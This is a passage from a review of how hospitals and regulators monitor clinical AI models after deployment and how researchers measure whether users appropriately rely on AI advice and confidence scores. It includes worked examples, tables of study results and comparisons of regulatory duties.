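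In a demonstration on sepsis data, the main rules for the new version applied in this order:

1. Reject it if its recall on a fixed test set is below 65%.
2. Send it for clinical review if recall is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or recall is more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3%.
3. Approve it conditionally if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70. The score is apparently the share of 34 features that have changed significantly, according to KS tests with a Bonferroni correction.
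4. Approve it if it passes all these checks.

The alarm about the current version is independent of this decision. It went off in two cases, and in both the drift score was above 0.90 and the current version had failed on the new batch.

| New data | Recall of new version | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five batches from the same hospital | 74–75% | 0 | Approve | No |
| Patients from another hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
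| Clean batch, contaminated training set | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 100 cases with extreme values | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| Clean batch | 82.4% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 25,000 corrupted cases | 42.8% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

A single scale from "approve" to "reject" could not represent the last case, in which the current version may be unsafe and no acceptable replacement exists. The hospital would then probably have to stop using the model.

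The fourth row is harder to defend. AEGIS approved a version with 69.7% recall after sending one with 70.2% for clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues report that a simpler configuration, without the separate alarm, would have sent both for review. They argue that danger in the field strengthens the case for a new version. But the approval depended on a fixed test set that contained no such extreme cases, so passing it was weak evidence that the new version would handle them.

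Afdideh and colleagues designed most of these batches to produce particular decisions, so the table shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't show that they detect real failures. In a more realistic test, they compared batches from the original hospital with batches from another. At the 0.30 threshold, the drift score detected none of the changes with 100 patients per batch, 11% with 200 and all of them with 500. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size. Even with 1,000 patients per batch, the score never reached 0.90. It also can't detect concept shift.

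A second demonstration used brain tumour scans and a simpler alarm, which went off whenever performance was lower on the latest batch than on the previous one. It went off in three of 12 rounds, when performance fell by 0.003, 0.023 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. With batches of 150 to 200 and the spread between patients, each fall was smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily explain all three. A hospital that used this rule would get many false alarms, which could lead to alert fatigue.

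Afdideh and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative and the study as a proof of concept. They used past data, assumed that expert labels were reliable, and did not measure the staff time the system would require.

### FAMOS

AEGIS is meant for manufacturers, who can retrain their models. Hospitals that buy a finished product usually can't retrain it, but they can monitor its inputs, its outputs and how staff respond. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested such a service at two large National Health Service (NHS) trusts in the UK. "Federated" means each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

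The study was a simulation with past chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, and two commercial AI products. It monitored three things without using any labels:

- For the inputs, it converted each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged images far from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 at the first site, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or image artefacts. The method set its threshold close to the 90th percentile of the same images, so it would flag just under a tenth of almost any collection. The flags can help staff find bad images, but their number is not evidence of drift.
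- For the outputs, it used CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report a given finding. One product showed changes in three findings and the other in one. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, with no correction for the number of charts. A product with 20 findings, each monitored in both directions, would produce two false alarms on average.
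- For the users, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's results on 180 X-rays each, over ten sessions in three months. Agreement stayed stable at the first site. At the second, the fitted model implies that it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last.

Rising agreement could mean that readers were becoming over-reliant, or that they had learned when the product was right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which without correct answers. The sites also differed in who did the work and when. At the first, experienced radiographers did it in dedicated sessions, while at the second, doctors fitted it around clinical duties and on-call shifts. No individual reader crossed the limit that would have signalled a change in behaviour.

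The study reports results for inputs and outputs from only one site because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted the other site's data. Someone has to be responsible for keeping the data as well as for reading the alarms. The study didn't test what staff would do in response to an alarm or whether patients would benefit.

### Duties in the United States

Under FDA guidance issued in August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan specifies which changes the manufacturer may make to the model and what tests they must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within it need no further submission. If the plan covers retraining, the manufacturer can therefore respond quickly to an alarm by retraining the model. Otherwise, it may need a new authorisation first.

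The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers are not required to have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only a minority of devices authorised in 2024 documented one. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the guidance also does not specify which metrics should trigger an update, how large a decline is acceptable or how to test for drift.

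After authorisation, the FDA can order recalls and require changes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the agency depends heavily on manufacturers to report problems. The FDA's database of adverse events collects reports of individual incidents, and a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic and colleagues, examined 943 reports about 823 AI devices. Much of the information was missing, vague or misleading, and the reports did not cover the most significant risks, such as unrepresentative training data.

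Some models fall outside this system. The original Epic sepsis model had no FDA clearance and was subject only to hospital oversight, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). The FDA has published a discussion paper on possible ways to monitor devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October 2026, as TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports, but the discussion paper creates no duties.

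### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products on the market. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs approval from an independent body. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, the "deployer".

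| Article | Who must act | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system, and override or stop it | How many errors those people must catch |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | What to measure and how often |
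| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Which detection method to use and how large a decline requires action |

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the Medical Device Regulation is therefore still the main source of binding monitoring duties for these devices.

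According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), legal commentators consider Article 72 and Article 73's incident-reporting rules the strictest post-deployment duties in any current AI-specific law. A provider could still meet them without monitoring effectively, for example by testing its data once a year with a method that rarely detects harmful shifts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a system at an Indian health centre that schedules and places orders without a human. If the Act applied there, the ability to stop the system would be enough to comply, and the Act would not settle whether the system should have been allowed to place orders at all.

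The Act also lets a provider make changes without a new assessment if it planned and documented them in advance. But it is unclear when other changes are substantial enough to require one, and the EU has no full equivalent of the American change control plan.

### Vendor, hospital or regulator

Fang and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. A vendor knows the model and its training data, can repair it, and may be able to combine evidence from many customers. In the earlier worked example, an always-valid test needed about 3,000 labelled cases to detect a rise in errors. A hospital with ten labelled cases a day would need 300 days to collect them, but 20 such hospitals pooling their cases would need only 15. However, vendors often don't know patients' outcomes or whether staff follow the model's outputs. Pooled data can also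 hide a failure at one site, and vendors have a commercial reason to play down bad results.

A model that works at a famous medical centre may fail in a small community clinic, and a legal expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed feared nobody would notice. Hospitals have the patient records, can see how staff use a model and can stop using it at once. But they often can't inspect a commercial model or its training data, and don't know how it performs elsewhere.

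Hospitals may also have too many models to watch. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Its vendors' performance reports each covered a single feature, which made comparison difficult. Mount Sinai in New York, with more than 100 uses of AI, has a dedicated team that tests higher-risk tools and monitors them after launch, but few smaller hospitals could afford such a team.

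A regulator can compel vendors and hospitals to report, can compare products across the country, and can act without a stake in sales. But it has the least information about daily use, and the FDA's database shows how little a regulator learns from incident reports alone. Regulators would need hospitals or vendors to produce regular figures on accuracy.

Many proposals therefore divide the work among several parties. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* would make developers accountable for design and updates, hospitals for local testing and governance, and clinicians for how they use each output. This division fits the information each party has, but it could recreate the responsibility vacuum if everyone assumes that someone else is monitoring the system.

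An informaticist interviewed by Owens and colleagues suggested borrowing an arrangement from laboratory medicine. US hospitals must check approved laboratory tests locally, undergo inspections and appoint a director who answers for the laboratory. A similar director for AI could delegate the work but would remain responsible for it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that a named person or body outside the team that runs a model should be able to trigger a review, with the power to restrict, suspend or withdraw the model. Either arrangement would make clear who receives an alarm, though it would not make the statistics easier.

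## What appropriate reliance is and how it is measured

Even when an organisation monitors a model well, users still decide in each case whether to act on the model's output. Researchers who want to improve those decisions need to measure them, but they have not agreed on how.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which false alarms commonly cause. Their third term, "abuse", means automating a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result.

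Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe a case of each of the two user failures. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some workers rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that such failures depend partly on how well people's trust matches what the automation can do, and they describe the match with these terms:

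- Calibration is the correspondence between the level of trust and the automation's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.
- Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. A user who trusts a model that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution.
- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A radiologist might trust a detector on large haemorrhages but not on faint ones (functional specificity), or trust it less after the hospital changes its scanners (temporal specificity).

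Like confidence scores, a user's trust needs to vary between outputs as well as be well calibrated on average, because a user who trusts every output equally has no basis for choosing which ones to overrule.

### Trust, reliance, bias and aversion

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Time pressure, for example, can keep nurses from consulting a model they trust or lead them to follow one they distrust.

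Automation bias and algorithm aversion can cause inappropriate reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. By this definition, a user who follows a wrong output when no such evidence is available has over-relied but has not shown automation bias. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that algorithm aversion leads people to ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. Users can also under-rely on a system for other reasons, such as overconfidence in their own judgement.

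People's stated trust in an AI can differ from their behaviour, so a trust questionnaire can miss differences in reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Half also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. Average trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.40 on a seven-point scale with the highlights and 4.45 without. But when participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, those who saw the highlights changed their answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. This difference was only borderline significant.

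Trust ratings partly predict how often people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A user who checks advice out of distrust may still accept it when it is correct. Personality scales can be even more misleading. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

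Stated intentions have a similar limitation, because they don't show what people would actually do. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard, then asked how willing they would be to rely on it in later decisions. Asking about intentions was practical because a dashboard gives no advice to accept or reject.

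### A worked example

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and may then change their own. The AI is right on 80 and the user is initially right on 70. When the two agree, the user keeps their answer.

| User's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 6 |
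| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The pair gets 80 cases right. That is 10 more than the user alone but no better than the AI alone, although at least one of them had the right answer in 94 cases. The usual measures describe this result very differently:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate: final answers that match the AI's | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| Switch rate: disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer | 26 of 38 | 68% |
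| Over-reliance: wrong AI answers that the user ends up sharing | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Under-reliance: right AI answers that the user rejects | 6 of 80 | 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance: wrong first answers corrected when the AI is right | 18 of 24 | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance: right first answers kept when the AI is wrong | 6 of 14 | 43% |

The agreement rate and the switch rate don't depend on whether the user or the AI is right, so neither can show whether reliance is appropriate. The agreement rate also includes 62 cases in which the user would have given the same answer without advice.

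For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, the AI predicts 10 and the doctor settles on 7, the doctor has moved 3 of the 6 days towards the AI's prediction, so the weight is 50%. This weight also measures influence whether or not the AI is correct. Reliance can also mean how much work people hand over. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, plan to measure it as the share of a sorting game that players delegate to a robot.

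Schemmer and colleagues devised the two relative measures. The measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In the example, 6 of the 14 cases counted as over-reliance are errors that the user had already made alone. In the other 8, the user switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

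"Over-reliance" can refer to different quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines it as the number of right answers that users abandon because of the AI, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. By this definition, the user whose over-reliance is 70% in the table has an over-reliance of 8 out of 38, or 21%.

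It is also unclear how much reliance is too much. Figliè and colleagues list three criteria that researchers have used, and the user in the example fails only one of them:

- Reliance is excessive if users accept more advice than the AI's accuracy warrants. The user's final answers match the AI's 88% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, so this reliance is excessive.
- Reliance is excessive if users accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The user accepts 70% of wrong answers and 92.5% of right ones, so this reliance is not excessive.
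- Reliance is excessive if users give up right answers for wrong advice more often than they correct wrong answers with right advice. The rates are 57% and 75%, so this reliance is not excessive either.

Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call reliance appropriate only if the pair outperforms both the user and the AI working alone. If users keep their answers whenever the AI agrees, the pair beats the AI when

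relative self-reliance × cases where only the user is right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases where only the AI is right.

Here both sides equal 6, because the user answers correctly in 6 cases where the AI is wrong and incorrectly in 6 where the AI is right. With one more case of the first kind, the user's reliance would count as appropriate. Since a single case in 100 can change the verdict, it is a poor guide to how well someone uses advice, and the two ratios are probably more useful.

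### Discrimination and readiness to accept advice

A user can correct more errors just by accepting more advice, but will also give up more right answers. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same trade-off when explanations included examples.

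Signal detection theory separates this general readiness from discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Among the 38 disagreements, let H be the share of right advice that the user follows (75%) and F the share of wrong advice (57%). The detection score introduced earlier is

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.67 − 0.18 = 0.49,

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. A d′ of zero means that the user follows right and wrong advice equally often. Readiness is

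c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −0.43,

where a negative value means a leaning towards accepting advice. If the strength of the evidence for the AI's answer is normally distributed with the same spread whether the advice is right or wrong, the theory predicts what would happen if either quantity changed:

| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cases right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example (d′ = 0.49) | 75% | 57% | 80.0 |
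| Same d′, no leaning either way | 60% | 40% | 78.7 |
| Same d′, best possible readiness | 91% | 80% | 80.6 |
| d′ = 1.5, best possible readiness | 87% | 35% | 85.9 |

Making this user more or less trusting could gain at most 0.6 cases in 100, while improving the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong could gain about six. An interface designer who knew only that the user accepts 57% of wrong advice might add warnings to make the user more sceptical, but the second row shows that this could worsen the results.

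A score that counts both following right advice and rejecting wrong advice can rise even when people get no better at telling the two apart. If most advice is right, people will score better simply by following more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

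All these figures need many cases to be precise. With only 14 chances to keep a right answer when the AI is wrong, a relative self-reliance of 43% is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 21% and 67%. A more accurate AI produces fewer such chances.

### Reasonable decisions that turn out badly

Suppose a user's own answer has a 60% chance of being right, the AI's has a 95% chance, and nothing in the case suggests an error. The user follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. This is over-reliance by the definitions used so far, even though a user who always followed such advice would do much better than one who didn't. The user could avoid this kind of over-reliance entirely only by already knowing the answer.

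Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore judge reliance by what a rational person could achieve with the same information. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the user's own:

γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's answer).

The appropriate level is the one that a rational decision-maker would have. This imagined person sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues then compare four payoffs:

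- The baseline R₀ is what the rational person would get by always following the AI or always following the user, whichever is better.
- The benchmark R is what the rational person would get by choosing case by case.
- The constrained benchmark Rᵐ is the best score possible at the actual user's reliance level.
- B is the actual user's score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that the combination could add, and the user's shortfall has two parts:

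reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)
discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

In the worked example, R₀ and B are both 80. If the best use of the information in each case corresponds to a d′ of 1.5, R is 85.9, and the rational person would follow the AI in 68% of disagreements, as often as the actual user does. The reliance loss is practically zero and the discrimination loss is close to 100%, because the user follows the AI's advice the right amount but in the wrong cases.

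The rational person would follow wrong advice in about 5 of the 14 cases where only the user was right. An outcome-based measure counts those decisions as over-reliance, but Guo and colleagues' measure does not. Their measure also accounts for how serious an error is, which matters when one kind of error, such as missing a haemorrhage, is much worse than another.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret earlier experiments. In a study of law school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues had suspected that over-reliance was the reason explanations did not help. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment with hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained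 little from consulting their answers, so no interface could have done much to help the participants and the AI together outperform the AI alone.

### Objections to the rational standard

The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text or image, because the data then contain only one outcome per case and don't directly show how likely the advice was to be right. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the observed outcomes as if they were predictable. In the worked example, that bound would be 94, the score of someone who always knew which answer was right. It therefore brings back the hindsight that the definition was meant to remove. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases, which discards some information that a rational person could use. Their conclusions about the three experiments they analysed held with both methods,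 but the size of the discrimination loss depends on which method is used.

The framework also assumes that users form their own prediction before consulting the AI. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may have had no opinion about the patient beforehand. Because the rational person can choose only between the user's first answer and the AI's, the framework cannot represent a doctor who looks again because the AI disagrees and finds a third diagnosis.

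Reliance loss can also be misread when a model's accuracy has changed. If an AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% after an unnoticed distribution shift, a user who still follows it almost always is acting reasonably on what the hospital has told them, but a benchmark calculated from current cases would show a large reliance loss. The loss is real, but it results from the user's outdated information rather than poor judgement, so the remedy is to tell them that accuracy has fallen.

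Researchers disagree about whether a good expected payoff is enough to make reliance appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier view that if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%, it is appropriate always to rely on the machine. Raees and Papangelis object that people who accept every output of an accurate system are merely complying with it. The disagreement is about the person's role. If the only aim is to get the most cases right, always accepting the output may be best. But someone with a duty to oversee the system, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk uses, fails in that duty by never checking, even while the results are good, and won't notice when the model deteriorates.

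The decision-theoretic account seems better for evaluating an interface because it doesn't count unforeseeable errors against users. The two ratios by Schemmer and colleagues, however, are much easier to calculate and need no model of a rational person. A study that reports both ratios and the number of cases behind each gives readers most of what they need to separate discrimination from readiness.

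### How studies measure reliance now

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, and found 22 among 729 results. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 under-reliance. Ten studies judged reliance by whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, and another ten took the user's first answer into account, as Schemmer and colleagues do. The other two measured "dominance", which is whether the AI's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful overall.

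Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer before they saw the advice. This makes the relative measures possible but may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may be slower to give up an answer they have already committed to, which could explain why their participants corrected so few errors. They suggest predicting the first answer from the answers of people who worked without an AI, though this would also be an approximation.

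Twenty studies used lay participants or crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments. Participants classified birds, judged hotel reviews or found their way out of mazes, and in 45% of the studies the task was not relevant to their expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Such experiments are cheap and can recruit hundreds of people, but they leave out much of what affects reliance at work. A crowd worker who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents, doesn't have to justify the decision to a patient or a manager, and may not know enough to notice the error. Experts could therefore be better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, although they might also reject more correct advice if they overestimate their own skill.

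Experiments can also use an unrealistic mix of cases. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw. This gave them enough errors to measure relative self-reliance. It also made reluctance to follow the AI sensible, since participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, compared with the AI's 50%. If the AI were right 86% of the time, the same reluctance would lead to more mistakes, so results about how readily people follow the AI may not carry over to normal use.

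Few of the studies followed people long enough to see whether their reliance changed with experience or with the system's performance. Nearly all also used tasks with a fixed correct answer, where people could accept or reject the system's answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output may be partly correct, or may concern a question with no agreed answer. A user who keeps three good paragraphs of a draft and deletes a false one has relied on the model appropriately, but none of the ratios above can measure this.

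## Showing users how confident the model is

A confidence display puts a score next to each output, so that users can follow the outputs with high scores and question the rest. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The score tracks correctness, so outputs with high scores are right more often than outputs with low scores.
2. Users understand what the score means.
3. Users act on it, following high scores more readily than low ones.
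4. Users know something the model doesn't, so their own judgement is better on at least some outputs with low scores.

In the previous section's worked example, the user and the AI disagree on 38 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of those. Suppose the AI's confidence score is high on 20 of the 38, where the AI is right 17 times, and low on the other 18, where it is right 7 times. A user who follows the AI only when the score is high gets 17 + 11 = 28 of the disagreements right. That brings the user's total to 84 of the 100 questions, compared with 80 for the AI alone. If the AI were also right in most of the low-score disagreements, the user would do better to follow it every time, and the score would not help.

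### Whether scores improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people predicted other people's incomes with help from a model. The display showed the model's confidence as the number of times out of 10 that it would be right. Participants followed the model more when its confidence was high, but the joint decisions did not become more accurate. People and the model tended to be wrong about the same cases, so participants who rejected a doubtful prediction did not have a better one of their own.

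Another experiment did find a benefit. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. Participants answered first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with one of six kinds of extra support. Those who saw the AI's confidence alongside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). That group had only 18 people, and some of the improvement may have come from the AI's answers.

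*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the accompanying explanation.

### Miscalibrated scores

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer, with its confidence shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and could change their own answer. After 10 practice tasks, they did 30 more without feedback. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence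 score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

In the first experiment, participants were asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most thought the confidence scores were appropriate. They had little chance of noticing the miscalibration, because a 10-point gap amounts to one extra error in 10 practice tasks, and even during practice nobody told them which answers were wrong.

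In the second experiment, participants read a notice about the AI's calibration before they started and received feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then described its calibration correctly, but their decisions hardly improved. The table gives the average results for the 30 main tasks, with the middle two columns estimated from the published averages.

| Average score | Notice and feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Net gain |
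|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 70% | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Without the notice, people with the overconfident AI gave up more right answers, and people with the underconfident AI corrected fewer wrong ones. The notice about overconfidence halved the number of right answers people gave up, but they also rejected more of the AI's correct advice. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy was the same. They had become less willing to accept advice, but not much better at telling right advice from wrong.

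This doesn't mean disclosure always causes under-reliance. Participants received the notice along with feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The notice also illustrated overconfidence with an AI that was 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too much. A notice with the actual figures might work better, but the experiment didn't test one. Li, Yang and colleagues still favour telling users about miscalibration, though they consider better calibration the real solution.

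### High confidence in wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% unaided.

On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the outcome, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five had medium confidence.

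Fregosi and colleagues call the two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but even a calibrated system gives some wrong answers high confidence scores. The 18-point gap therefore doesn't show how much a developer would gain by recalibrating a model. Differences in puzzle difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because each puzzle came with the same advice and label for every participant.

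The experiment is better evidence that people act on confidence labels even when the labels are nearly worthless. The label was misleading on seven of the 15 puzzles marked high or low confidence. Participants still tended to accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. They also rated the high-confidence advice as more useful (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale).

### Learning what a score means

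People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they quickly find out which outputs were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants decided whether the AI was right and received immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

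| AI's scores | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)],

where c is the AI's score and v is how likely the participant thinks it is that the AI is right. The value b represents general trust, and w represents sensitivity to the score. At first, participants treated a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. In the group whose scores were too high, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9 over 50 trials, while w rose to about 2.8. A score of 50% then meant about a 13% chance to them, and a score of 90% meant about 99%.

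Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. In the easier conditions, feedback was instant and an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, which made learning much easier than it would be for a doctor who waits weeks for a biopsy result.

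A preregistered study of skin lesions found no sign of such learning when participants didn't see the correct answers. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 UK adults 15 cases each. Each case came with a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and could earn a bonus for good estimates.

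The researchers expected participants' trust to match the AI's performance better with experience, but found no evidence that it did. In one analysis, trust fell slightly over the sequence, but the trend was no longer significant once they accounted for the different introductions the groups had received. This evidence about calibration is indirect, because the researchers could not reliably estimate from their models how calibration itself changed over the sequence.

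Ventura and colleagues also suggest that participants noticed how good the predictions were. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance. But the AI's performance differed between sets, so that gap would vary even if everyone gave identical trust ratings. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so the 31% figure probably greatly overstates how much participants noticed.

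### Users' confidence in themselves

Users' confidence in their own answers also affects whether they adopt the model's. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements involving 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. This is sensible if people are more confident when they are right.

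A confidence display can weaken the link between people's self-confidence and their accuracy. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's during a randomised experiment, and that the effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved. For most participants, self-confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence in their decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. The correctness of its advice changed their confidence by only about 0.14 points.

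Even perfectly calibrated scores may combine badly with what users know. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for some distributions of cases, a rational person can never make optimal decisions from such scores. It proposes a further requirement, alignment: if both the AI and the user are more confident that something will happen in one case than in another, it should be at least as likely to happen in that case. The largest violation is

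maximum alignment error = max [P(Y = 1 | a, h) − P(Y = 1 | a′, h′)], for a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′,

where a and a′ are the AI's confidence that Y = 1 in the two cases, and h and h′ are the user's.

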